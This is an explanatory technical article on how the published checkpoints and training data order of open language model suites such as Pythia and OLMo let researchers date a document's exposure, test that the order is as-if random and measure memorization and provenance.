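# Using known training data order in open language models to study the effects of exposure

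## What open checkpoint suites release and why the order of the data is useful

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train one by running a huge body of text through it and repeatedly adjusting it to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. Most then publish only the finished model, or only sell access to it. A few also publish copies of the model from many points during training, the training text, and the order in which that text went in. The two main examples are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

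With these materials, an outsider can look up when a particular text entered training and compare the model's behavior shortly before and shortly after. Developers usually shuffle the text before training, so the timing is close to random, which removes many of the usual reasons to distrust a before-and-after comparison. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the broader case for such work in *Position*. They argue that much AI research treats the finished model as a fixed object and asks why it gave some answer, whereas explaining why it developed the behavior at all requires evidence from the training run.

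### The vocabulary of a training run

Models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in the first OLMo models). Documents differ in length, but training hardware runs more efficiently on equal blocks, so developers commonly join the tokenized documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of one fixed length, such as 2,048 tokens. These pieces are called packed sequences. The drawback, according to Ai2's *Datasets and Data loading* (a guide to the institute's training software), is that a document is often split across two sequences and unrelated documents share one.

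A batch is a set of sequences processed together, and a step is one update of the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, computed from one batch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved after a known step. An epoch is one full pass over the training text. The learning rate sets the size of the updates and follows a schedule. In the first OLMo models, it rose for 5,000 steps and then fell linearly to a tenth of its peak, so for most of the run later texts produced smaller updates than earlier ones.

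The data order is the list of which sequences were in the batch at each training step. It usually comes from a random seed, a number that starts a pseudo-random generator. The same seed, code and data give the same order every time, so developers can release the order without publishing the list, as long as they release everything that generates it. When researchers say that a model "saw" or "read" a text, they mean only that the text was in a batch used for one of the model's updates. Each such occasion is an exposure.

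### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of models built for research on training, with consistency between models prioritized over performance. The suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), and two models of each size. One was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. For each version of the data, all eight sizes were trained on the same batches in the same order, so differences between a small model and a large one cannot come from the order.

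Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on. The model trains on about a million sequences between checkpoints that are 1,000 steps apart.

Exposure counts depend on the length of the training runs. All models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The standard Pile has 334 billion, so the standard models may not have trained on all of it. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times, starting the second pass at roughly step 99,000. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count exposures with the suite's data loader (the code that assembles the batches) rather than from the corpus. They released the tokenized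 files and a script that reproduces the loader, so users can print the contents of any batch.

EleutherAI replaced all the Pythia models in April 2023 to fix inconsistencies in the original suite, according to the project's changelog as copied on Ecosyste.ms. An analysis should therefore not mix checkpoints from the two releases.

EleutherAI later added PolyPythias, a set of fifty training runs that vary the random seed. A seed can control both the order of the data and the random weights from which training starts. In some of the 160-million-parameter models, EleutherAI separated the two by changing only the starting weights. The *pile preshuffled seeds* release provides index files for the data orders of ten seeds. Each seed's files map the documents, the sequences cut from them and the shuffle of those sequences.

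### OLMo

*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to a larger corpus. Its models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on at least 2 trillion tokens from Dolma, a public dataset, almost seven times as many as Pythia. Each run used the same shuffle, and the release lets users rebuild every batch. Some runs continued into a second epoch with a new shuffle. Ai2's README at the time linked to a data order file for each epoch of each model. The file is a list of sequence numbers. A batch holds 2,048 sequences, so the first 2,048 entries are the first batch, the next 2,048 are the second, and so on.

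Ai2 released OLMo 2 with thousands of checkpoints and a specialized data mixture for the last part of training, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes. This shorter, late stage is now usually called mid-training. According to Ai2's *OLMo* code repository, the first stage used 4 or 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text, and the second used 50 to 300 billion tokens of text chosen for quality. Because Ai2 selected the texts for the second stage, a text's position in the training order is random only relative to other texts in the same stage, which limits the comparisons researchers can make.

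Ai2 ran mid-training several times for each model size, with different seeds. For the 1B model, it ran the same 50 billion tokens in three orders and kept the final checkpoint of seed 42 as the official model. For the 7B and 13B models, it averaged the weights of the separate runs. The published final 7B model is therefore not a checkpoint from any single run, and a study of exposure has to use the runs that went into the average. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* offers checkpoints every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, but they come from a later re-run that is not identical to the original, so combining the two series would introduce a break unrelated to the data.

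In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used the released seeds to rebuild the seed-42 order of the 1B model's mid-training stage. They trained a second model on the data in that order, with some documents swapped in, and had an independent audit verify the order afterwards. This is better evidence that the order can be rebuilt than a developer's statement, though it covers only one stage of one model.

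### Released data is not released order

As of late 2026, the order is recoverable for these models:

| Suite | What it covers | Route to the order | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, two versions of the Pile, 154 checkpoints per model | Loader script and tokenized files | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias | Fifty runs with varied seeds | Index files for ten seeds | EleutherAI |
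| OLMo (2024) | 1B and 7B models, 2 to 3 trillion tokens | A data order file for each epoch | Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B and 13B, both stages | Published seeds, settings and data files; audited for the 1B model's mid-training | Ai2, Banaei and colleagues |

The order of the training data is less settled for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained in three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and a final 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. The team released all intermediate checkpoints and the actual training tokens. The names of the 7B checkpoints give the stage and step, as Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* explains. But the token files alone don't determine the order in which they were used, because they can be read in different orders. MaxText, a separate training library, reads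 them through its own sampler, according to its *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*. The likely way to recover the original order is to run the data loader from the public versions of Ai2's official training scripts, which Ai2's *All-in-one for researchers* points to. This should reproduce the batches without training anything, but researchers should check the result before relying on it, as Banaei and colleagues did for OLMo 2.

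Ettinger and colleagues also class Marin and Apertus as fully open because they provide data along the course of development. The LLM360 project has released checkpoints of its 7B models Amber and Crystal, and *What do Language Models Learn and When* (2026) uses them alongside Pythia and OLMo to study the sequence in which skills appear. That work needed only about 20 checkpoints per model and did not use the data order. An exposure study depends on the order, which the label "fully open" does not guarantee is available. Anyone planning such a study on Marin, Apertus or LLM360 would first need to look for an order file or a loader with its seed.

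A training data order can also be released without a suite. For example, a dataset card with the heading *This data is from 13B-en training* holds the shuffled indices for a single 13-billion-parameter run.

### The shuffle as an experiment

In an experiment on how training on a text affects a model, a researcher would randomly choose which texts to train on. A quasi-experiment uses an assignment that someone made for other reasons but that works much like random selection. Developers create such an assignment when they shuffle the training data. They shuffle to make training stable and even, without considering how any particular text will affect the model. The step at which a text appears is therefore as-if random, meaning that the process that set it is unrelated to the outcome.

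The Pythia checkpoint at step 70,000, for example, has just been trained on the million or so sequences of steps 69,001 to 70,000, but not yet on the million sequences of steps 70,001 to 71,000. Only the shuffle determined which sequences fell in which group, so on average the sequences in both groups should be equally long, equally hard to predict before training, and equally likely to come from Wikipedia or from a code archive. If the model gives a higher average probability to the group it was trained on, exposure is the natural explanation.

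The comparison stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Write $Y_c(s)$ for the model's score on a text at checkpoint $c$ if the text was in the batch at step $s$, and $Y_c(\infty)$ for the score if it was in no batch at all. The effect of the exposure is

$$Y_c(s) - Y_c(\infty).$$

The second term is the counterfactual score, which the same model would have had if it had not trained on the text. This score cannot be observed for a text the model has already trained on. But if a text comes after checkpoint $c$ in the training order, and no other copy came earlier, its score at $c$ is $Y_c(\infty)$, because later updates cannot have affected the weights at $c$. The average score on texts the model has not yet trained on can therefore stand in for the missing counterfactual scores. Comparing one text's scores at steps 69,000 and 70,000 would not isolate the effect of training on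 it, because the model improves on nearly all text between two checkpoints, at least early in training, whether or not it has trained on that text.

Banaei and colleagues trained a second model on the same sequences as Ai2's released run, in the same order, except at 24,081 of about 12.2 million positions, where they inserted their own documents. Ai2's run therefore gives the counterfactual score for each inserted document, the score without training on it. This removes the need for a substitute, but few researchers will have such a closely matched pair of runs.

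"Without the text" can also mean two things. In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues separate methods based on hypothetically reshuffling the data and training again from methods that hold the actual run fixed and estimate how a text affected that specific model. They complain that researchers often confuse the two in published work. A before-and-after comparison is of the second kind because, although it averages over many texts, it does so within one training run.

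The order is useful only if it doesn't depend on content. Ai2's *Source code for olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader* includes an option that shuffles within each source and then puts the sources one after another to create a curriculum. Under that setting, late texts differ in kind from early ones, so researchers need to test the order rather than rely on a label that reads "shuffled".

Even a fully random order randomizes only when the model trains on a text, not whether the text is in the dataset. Inclusion was decided earlier, by people and their filters. Dolma, for instance, was filtered by language, quality and content and then deduplicated, so the web pages that remained are not comparable to those that were removed. During the first epoch, the order also determines which texts the model has trained on so far. At step 70,000, many texts are still unseen and can serve as the comparison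 group. By the end of a complete epoch none are left, and the shuffle only allows a comparison between texts seen early and texts seen late. That difference could be zero even if training on a text had a large effect, as long as the effect were equally large whenever the text was seen.

So the order alone does not show how training on a text at all affected the finished model, which is usually the one people care about. The standard Pythia models may partly solve this, because their training stopped with around a tenth of the Pile's tokens apparently unused. If the shuffle decided which texts were left over, those texts are a fair comparison group for the final checkpoint. Otherwise, researchers have to randomize which texts are included. Banaei and colleagues did this with 7,814 pairs of similar documents, using a coin flip to decide which document in each pair to insert and which to hold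 out.

### What the exposure might change

Memorization is the most direct effect of exposure to measure. A researcher can measure the probability the model assigns to text it trained on, or check whether the model reproduces that text. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. Because this test uses the training sequence itself, the known data order gives the exact training step at which the model saw it.

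A model has learned a fact if it can answer a question about it correctly, even in wording that appears in no training document. Many documents can state the same fact, so a common fact has no single date of exposure. The Pythia team therefore counted how often the relevant names and numbers had appeared by each checkpoint. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with those counts across facts after about step 65,000. Frequency may not be the cause, because frequent facts differ from rare ones in many other ways. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, came closer to an experiment. According to Ai2, they restarted OLMo from early, middle and late checkpoints and inserted invented information roughly every 100 steps, leaving the rest of the batch unchanged.

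A disposition is a tendency that shows across many situations, such as a bias, a tone, or a readiness to deceive. No single document contains it, and there may be none whose date would be the right one to look up. The Pythia team studied gender bias without using the timing of documents. Masculine and feminine pronouns occur throughout a shuffled corpus, so no useful checkpoint falls before them. The team went back to the checkpoint before the last 21 billion tokens of training, about 7% of the run, replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and trained again on otherwise identical data in the same order. They then used WinoBias, which measures which pronouns a model links to which occupations. At each of the four model sizes, the retrained model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than the original, and at 6.9 billion parameters the bias changed direction.

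## Finding the step at which a document was seen

Training batches consist of packed sequences, so documents don't have step numbers. To find when a document was used in training, a researcher has to work out which sequences contain it, where those sequences are in the shuffled order, which batch each one falls in, and which saved checkpoint comes next. This requires the original tokenized text, the seed or the saved shuffle, and the version of the data loader used in the run.

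### Pythia

EleutherAI has done most of this work for Pythia by publishing both versions of the Pile in training order. The standard version, *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, is a set of 30-gigabyte files with a small index file. According to the project's README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, a user downloads the files, merges them with `unshard_memmap.py`, copies the index file into the same folder, and runs `batch_viewer.py` with a first and last step. The output is a table of token numbers with one sequence per row. Each row has 2,049 tokens, one more than the model's sequence length, because the model makes 2,048 predictions per sequence and does not predict the first token.

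A row's number in this file is its position in training, and the rest is arithmetic. For a sequence at position $i$, counting from zero, the batch $b$ and the first regular checkpoint $c$ that has trained on it are

$$b = \lfloor i/1024 \rfloor, \qquad c = 1000 \times (\lfloor b/1000 \rfloor + 1).$$

For example, dividing the sequence position 50,000,000 by the batch size of 1,024 gives 48,828.125, so that sequence is in batch 48,828. Batches are numbered from 0, so this batch produces update 48,829. The last regular checkpoint before that update is step 48,000, and the first after it is step 49,000, by which time the model has made 171 further updates on other text. For a randomly placed sequence the average delay is about 500 updates, so even the first score after exposure includes some forgetting.

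Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. Checkpoint 49,000 has trained on batches 0 to 48,999, so the first saved checkpoint trained on a sequence in batch 49,000 is checkpoint 50,000. The version of the viewer script quoted in a user's bug report also reads one row past the end of the requested range, so a request for one batch returns 1,025 rows, the last of which belongs to the next batch.

EleutherAI also publishes the tokenized Pile as unshuffled documents, for people who want to repeat the training. When the user in the same bug report ran the viewer on those files, it stopped with an error because documents of uneven length don't fit into rows of 2,049. Another problem produces no error and affects three of the original Pythia models that EleutherAI later replaced (160M, 410M and 1.4B). EleutherAI trained these three with batches twice as large and relabeled their checkpoints to match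 the others by tokens, so the one named "step1000" comes from step 500.

Anyone starting from a document in the unshuffled Pile, or working with one of the extra seeds, needs to know how the loader gets from documents to rows. EleutherAI's *NEOX / megatron /data /gpt2_dataset.py* (2024), a copy of the loader code, builds three lists:

- The document index is a shuffled list of documents.
- The sample index records, for each packed sequence, the document it starts in and how far into that document.
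- The shuffle index gives the order in which training uses the sequences.

NVIDIA's *datasets package* documents the same three lists for the related Megatron software. To date a document, one finds it in the first list, uses the second to identify the sequences that contain its text, and looks up those sequences in the third. Their positions in the third list are the $i$ of the formula. For the extra seeds, according to a dataset card on Hugging Face, users can keep the same tokenized Pile and give the loader the index files for the seed they want. The original models used seed 1234.

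### OLMo

Ai2's README for the first OLMo models includes a short function, `get_batch_instances`, that takes a batch number, looks up that batch's entries in the data order file and returns their tokens. To use it, a researcher must first download the tokenized corpus and point the data paths in the training configuration to the local copy.

This finds the texts seen at a given step, but an exposure study usually needs to find the step at which a given text was seen. OLMo-core, Ai2's newer training library, has a function that lists where each document starts and ends in a token file. The loader cuts each file into sequences and numbers them consecutively across all the files. According to MaxText, which reads the same files, tokens at the end of a file that don't fill a sequence are dropped.

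Suppose a document occupies tokens 10,000 to 13,000 of a file, the sequences are 4,096 tokens long, and the earlier files contain 1,000,000 sequences. The document starts in the file's sequence 2 and ends in sequence 3, which are numbers 1,000,002 and 1,000,003 overall. The researcher looks for both numbers in the shuffled order. If they are at positions 3,000,000 and 9,500,000, and a batch holds 512 sequences, the model trained on the first part of the document in batch 5,859 and on the second in batch 18,554, nearly 13,000 steps later.

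Where Ai2 has published no order file, OLMo-core's data loader can generate one. *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* shows that the loader adds the seed to the epoch number (counted from 1), seeds the random generator with the sum, shuffles the sequence numbers and saves the result. Several mistakes here produce no error message. The default seed is 0, so forgetting to set the seed produces an order that looks plausible but doesn't match the actual run. A second epoch has its own shuffle, and its positions start again from zero, so the researcher has to add the number of steps in the first epoch. The library also lets the batch size change during a run, in which case dividing positions by a single batch size gives the wrong steps and the researcher has to count tokens instead.

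The data order depends on the file list as well as the seed. MaxText computes a fingerprint from the sequence length, number format, tokenizer and list of files, because a change in any of them would silently produce different batches. OLMo-core saves a similar fingerprint in the loader's state, along with the seed, the epoch and the number of batches processed. If the fingerprint of the local data differs, loading that state fails with a warning about a different data order. So if a released checkpoint comes with its loader state, the simplest way to check the local data against it is to load that state.

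### Text the model never read, and text it read twice

The standard Pythia models never reached about a tenth of the Pile. Those sequences have a place in the full shuffle but no training step. Their positions are 146,432,000 or higher, which correspond to batch numbers of 143,000 or more. They probably don't appear in the preshuffled download at all. Its 21 files hold at most about 315 billion of the 334 billion tokens, assuming no file is larger than 30 gigabytes and each token takes two bytes. If the sequences are missing, anyone who wants to use the unread text as a comparison group would have to rebuild the full order from the unshuffled files.

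Long documents are harder to classify as seen or unseen, because the model may have been trained on only part of them. If a document spans two sequences and the shuffle places them independently, there is about an 18% chance that the model was trained on exactly one of them. Partly seen documents belong in neither the seen nor the unseen group.

The deduplicated models may have been trained on some documents twice before being trained on others once. The 2024 copy of EleutherAI's loader lists every document once per epoch and then shuffles the whole list together, so a document's second copy can come early in training. Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing models shortly before and shortly after update 98,787, during which one pass over the corpus would end, but this assumes that the run finished the first pass before starting the second.

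The two arrangements produce quite different exposure counts:

| | Separate shuffle for each pass | One shuffle over both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never read | 0% | about 8% |
| Read once | about 55% | about 40% |
| Read twice | about 45% | about 52% |
| First possible repeat | around step 98,787 | anywhere |

These figures are calculated from the token counts and apply to documents short enough to fit in one sequence. It isn't clear which column describes the released models. They used an older version of the library, v1.0, and loaders of this family have differed on whether the last epoch joins the global shuffle. A code change recorded at ORNL (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) adds a decision on this. The way to find out is to take a few hundred documents from the first batches of the preshuffled file and search for them in the rest of it. If many second copies appear well before step 98,787,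 there was no boundary between the epochs.

The search has to look for documents, not whole rows. EleutherAI's loader shuffles documents before cutting them, so a second copy of a document has different neighbors and cut points. OLMo-core shuffles sequences it has already cut, so the same sequences return unchanged in a second epoch.

### Changed tokens, packing and filters

Re-tokenizing the original text is a common way to lose the order. A different tokenizer version, or different handling of the marker between documents, may add or remove a few tokens, and each one shifts every later sequence boundary. A reconstructed sequence then contains roughly the right text but starts a few words too early or too late, and the error grows further into the corpus. The README copied on Ecosyste.ms therefore recommends downloading the tokenized files, and it gives a checksum for the merged deduplicated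 file. For OLMo, the format described in Ai2's guide stores tokens as a bare run of numbers without recording how many bytes each one takes, so a file read with the wrong byte setting decodes to gibberish.

The calculations so far also assume that the loader joins documents end to end and cuts the result at fixed intervals. The guide lists alternatives, including one that packs whole documents into sequences and another that interleaves pieces of several documents. With these methods, dividing a document's location by the sequence length gives the wrong sequence, so the first step is to read the training configuration to see which method was used.

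Filters are harder to notice. The code for one of Ai2's data loaders defines a filter for individual sequences and imports a function that finds periodic ones, which repeat a short pattern. If a filter removes sequences, later ones move to earlier positions, so a reconstruction that ignores the filter matches the early batches but becomes increasingly misaligned. A filter could also leave a sequence in its batch but exclude it from the loss. The step numbers would stay correct, but the reconstruction would list an exposure to text from which the model learned nothing.

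### Searching for other copies

A document's position in the training order gives the step at which the model was trained on one copy of it. There may be other copies, since web pages get reposted, licenses recur in thousands of code files, and the Pile deliberately repeats some of its sources. When Biderman and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the Pile, it lost more than a third of its tokens. If a researcher misses an earlier copy, the score meant to measure performance before exposure comes from a model that had already been trained on the text.

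To find exact copies, it is best to search for several distinctive passages from each document, because another page may quote only one part. Searching the preshuffled Pythia file directly is useful because each hit's row number gives its step. A 50-token passage has about a 2% chance of being split between two rows, which is another reason to use several. Searching decoded text is safer than searching token numbers, since the same words can begin with a different token after a space than after a line break.

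The search has to cover every stage of training. Before re-running OLMo 2's mid-training on a rebuilt data order, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of pretraining and mid-training data for verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words with candidates that were supposed to be new to the model. They found overlaps for 156 candidates and replaced them. They note that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

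Finding near-exact copies requires a measure of similarity. For the deduplicated Pile, Biderman and colleagues used MinHashLSH with a threshold of 0.87. MinHash estimates the share of two documents' distinct short word runs that appears in both, and LSH (locality-sensitive hashing) groups documents so that only likely matches need comparing. If two pages have 1,000 distinct runs each and share 900, their similarity is 900/1,100, or 0.82, so both stay in the dataset. A long article that reprints a single paragraph from another also stays in. The deduplicated Pile can therefore still contain the same text more than once, and a study of particular documents should run its own search with a lower threshold.

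Neither method finds passages that state the same information in different words. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, addressed this by labeling every mention of a person, place or organization in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They trained 12 small models on this corpus, and a query for an entity returns every training step whose data mentions it. Depending on the setup, their index did better than string search for 66% to 80% of entities. As they retrieved more results, the precision of string search (the share of results that were correct) fell as low as 27%, while theirs stayed above 97%. The training data for Pythia and OLMo has no such labels, so a string search for a fact there gives a minimum number of exposures, and the first hit may not be the first exposure.

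For each document, the result should list every copy, the training step at which it appeared, how much of the document it covers, and whether it is exact.

### Checking the reconstruction

The easiest check is to read a few batches from the start, middle and end of the run. They should decode to ordinary text from mixed sources, often starting in the middle of a sentence. A second check is to calculate a document's step, print that batch, and look for the document in it. This catches arithmetic errors and misaligned tokens but not a wrong seed, because the step and the batch would both come from the same wrong order and the document would still appear.

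To confirm the order, the researcher has to consult the checkpoints. If the order is right, the model's log-likelihood for a sequence (the logarithm of the probability it gives the text) should jump in the interval when that sequence supposedly entered training. In Pythia, one could take a few thousand sequences from batches 48,000 to 48,999 and as many from batches 49,000 to 49,999, and score both groups at checkpoints 48,000, 49,000 and 50,000. The first group should gain more between the first two checkpoints, and the second group between the last two. With a wrong seed, both groups are random mixtures and should gain about equally. Repeating the test near the end of the run is worthwhile because drift from a filter or a changed file list would be largest there.

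A before-and-after check needs many documents, because the lack of a jump in likelihood for one document is almost no evidence about whether its date is right. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure raised the log-likelihood by an average of 0.022 nats per token, making each token about 2% more probable, and that the effect varied a lot between documents. With the matched run as a reference, they needed 13 pairs of similar documents to detect the effect reliably. They needed 87 when the reference was only an earlier published checkpoint, which is closer to what a before-and-after check has. Unmatched sequences vary more than matched pairs, so it is sensible to use thousands, and scoring them takes little compute. If they show no jump on average, the reconstructed order is probably wrong.

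## Checking that the order is as good as random

A correctly rebuilt data order may still not be random. The loader may have read the files in sorted order, changed the mixture partway through, or used a weak shuffling method. Any difference between early and late texts could then come from their content rather than from when they appeared in training.

### What the assumption says

The formal version of "as-if random" is exchangeability. Write $x_i$ for a training text and $t_i$ for its position in the order. The order is exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions,

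$$\{(x_i, t_i)\}_{i=1}^{n} \overset{d}{=} \{(x_i, \sigma(t_i))\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same joint distribution as". In other words, any reassignment of the positions among the texts was as likely as the one that happened. Three texts have six possible orders, each with probability one sixth. A loader that always put the longest text first would rule out four of them. A fixed seed strictly speaking determines the order in advance, but the assumption is still reasonable if the generator mixes well and nobody chose the seed with the content in mind.

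Random order makes early and late texts comparable, on average, in everything that was fixed before training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that if the texts at one step are a random draw from the corpus, the average effect of training on them at that step is the same as it would have been for the other texts in the corpus.

A single shuffle still leaves some imbalance. Suppose texts vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, and a researcher compares 1,000 early texts with 1,000 late ones. The two averages will typically differ by about 0.022 nats by chance, which is as large as the average effect of one exposure that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2.

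Exchangeability also doesn't keep other training conditions constant. At step 90,000, the model has had more training and the learning rate is lower than at step 10,000. If the final checkpoint scores early and late texts differently, their timing caused the difference, but the comparison can't show which aspect of timing was responsible.

### A permutation test

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, designed a test to show that one developer's model derives from another's. A palimpsest is a manuscript page on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing. The test looks for a similar pattern in a model, with later training texts leaving a stronger trace than earlier ones. It works as follows:

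1. Draw a random sample of training texts and note each one's position in the order. The team used excerpts of 64 tokens in its main tests.
2. Compute the log-likelihood that the model under test gives to each excerpt.
3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the log-likelihoods and the positions. It compares the two rankings, so a few extreme texts cannot dominate the result.
4. Shuffle the positions among the texts $m$ times, and recalculate the correlation each time.
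5. Count how many of the shuffled correlations are at least as large as the real one.

If $\phi$ is the real correlation and $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m$ are the shuffled ones, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \phi_j \geq \phi\}}{m + 1}.$$

With 999 shuffles, $p = 0.001$ if the correlation for the real order is larger than for every shuffle. If the model is unrelated to this training run, the real order is like one more shuffle, so its correlation is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The p-value is therefore exact if ties are broken at random, whatever the texts contain and however their likelihoods vary. This requires the original order to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the texts was equally likely.

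Reaching a p-value of $10^{-8}$ by counting would take about 100 million shuffles, so the team converted the correlation to a p-value with a standard formula based on the t-distribution. The formula is a very good approximation for large samples, but figures such as $10^{-60}$ are best read as "extremely small".

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With 100,000 excerpts, a correlation of 0.018 is enough for a p-value below $10^{-8}$, even though position accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in the ranks. The choice of excerpt also affects the result. In the first 7B OLMo model, excerpts from the start of a packed sequence gave the strongest signal.

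### Why a reference model adds power

Most of the variation in log-likelihood is unrelated to training order. For example, any competent model can predict a software license more easily than a list of serial numbers. To remove this variation, Kuditipudi and colleagues subtracted the log-likelihood that an independent reference model gave to the same text. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, the difference has 2% of the original variance, while the effect of the order remains. The p-value stays valid because the reference model's scores don't depend on the order under test.

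The gain was large for Pythia 6.9B trained on the deduplicated Pile:

| Reference model | p-value, 4 million tokens | p-value, 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.21 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.0012 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.013 | $8.1 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Pythia 6.9B | $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.0 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.0079 |

The Pythia reference models in the table were trained on the standard Pile, which has a different order. The best of them was the same size as the model under test and had nearly the same training text. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model of similar size, did much worse, probably because it was trained on different data and predicts different texts poorly.

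A reference model must not have been trained on data in the order being tested, because subtracting its scores would then remove part of the signal. This rules out other Pythia sizes trained on the same version of the Pile. The team tried an average of eleven Pythia models as the reference, several of which had been trained in the same order as the tested model. It gave a p-value of $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$, which is far weaker evidence than the standard 6.9B model gave alone, although the small models in the average probably also weakened the result.

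### What the test found in Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to 41 models made by further training Pythia and OLMo. The abstract reports a p-value of at most about $10^{-8}$ for all but six, but the detailed results list seven above that level: four Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters and three OLMo models with 7 billion. In three of the four Pythia models, the further training had done severe damage, raising average loss (the negative log-likelihood per token) on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. For two of the three OLMo models, the team had only the order of the first epoch, which leaves a weaker trace.

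The controls gave the expected results. The standard Pythia 6.9B model, which trained on much the same text in a different order, showed almost no correlation with the deduplicated order. Llama 3 8B, four OLMo models and a Pythia model trained with a different seed all gave p-values above 0.1. The team also tested 13 models derived from the standard Pythia series against the deduplicated order, both as a whole and by epoch. The smallest of the resulting 39 p-values was 0.014, which is about what chance would produce.

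These results show that the order of the training data leaves a trace in the weights, and that the trace usually survives further training. The results are averages over many texts, so they don't imply that anyone could tell from a finished model when it trained on a particular document. They also don't show whether texts from later in training score higher because the model saw them more recently or because the learning rate was lower by then.

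The test also exposed an error in the Pythia release. The model labeled `pythia-2.8b-deduped` showed no correlation with the deduplicated order ($p = 0.91$) but a very strong one with the standard order ($p = 1.2 \times 10^{-60}$), so it was probably trained on the standard Pile. Using it with the deduplicated order would produce wrong dates for every text. The older release, `pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0`, does match the deduplicated order. Lesci and colleagues had already excluded the 2.8B model from their study because its checkpoints did not seem to match the data order.

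### Balance checks

The permutation test assumes a random order, so a small p-value can't confirm that the order was random. If the loader had put easily predicted texts last, a model would give late texts higher likelihoods even if their timing had no effect. The result for the standard 6.9B model is better evidence of a random order. If the late texts in the deduplicated order were easier to predict regardless of timing, that model should have given them higher likelihoods too.

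This suggests a general check for balance. A researcher samples sequences from the whole run and records each one's source, document lengths, and difficulty, measured as log-likelihood under an independent model. None of these should vary with position in the run. The researcher should use the raw log-likelihood, because subtracting a second reference model's score could cancel the trend the check is meant to detect.

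A correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. If one source filled the middle third of the run, the correlation could still be zero. Dividing the run into about 20 periods and comparing the averages and source shares in each can reveal such a pattern. The permutation method can then test the differences by shuffling the positions many times and counting how often the periods differ as much as they do in the real order.

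The size of any imbalance matters more than whether it is statistically significant. With 100,000 sequences, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about plus or minus 0.006. A margin that small would be reassuring when studying an effect that produces a correlation of 0.1, but not one that produces a correlation of 0.005.

### Placebo tests before exposure

In a placebo test, the researcher uses an early checkpoint to score texts that the model has not yet trained on, then checks whether the scores vary with the texts' later positions in the training order. Later updates cannot change earlier weights, so any such pattern must have a cause other than exposure to those texts. Lesci and colleagues state this formally as the "no anticipation" assumption.

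In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026), who co-wrote the paper on the permutation test, describes a plot of a model's average loss on groups of texts from around steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. At checkpoint 80,000, the loss was lowest for the group from step 75,000 and rose steadily for the groups from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. The group from step 100,000, which the model had not yet trained on, had the highest loss. At checkpoint 25,000, the three groups from later steps had similar losses, as expected under a random order. A model trained on another order showed no separation between the groups at any checkpoint.

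Two comparisons can reveal different problems. Among texts the model has not yet trained on, a trend in scores across training positions suggests changing content or wrong dates. A gap between those texts and a held-out set, which the model never trains on, may mean that the held-out set was drawn differently or that some of the supposedly unseen texts had earlier copies in the training data. Earlier training on related texts (spillover) can also raise a text's score before the model trains on it, but under a random order this should affect all future positions equally.

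Like the balance check, a placebo test needs enough texts to detect an imbalance as small as the effect under study. It is most informative at the last checkpoint before exposure, when the model is closest to the one used for the main comparison.

### Separate training stages

Training in stages is the most common reason that a document's content is correlated with when the model sees it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* explains that developers used to use one data mixture for the whole run, as with GPT-3 and the early Llama models. Many now change the mixture during training and save small, high-quality sets of math and code for the end, because late data strongly influences the final model.

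Published stage boundaries may not mark every change in the data mixture. Marin, an open model-training project, changed the mixture for its 32B model at step 160,000, then added a Python code dataset at around step 174,000, in the middle of the final stage. A plot of each data source's share over time would show both changes.

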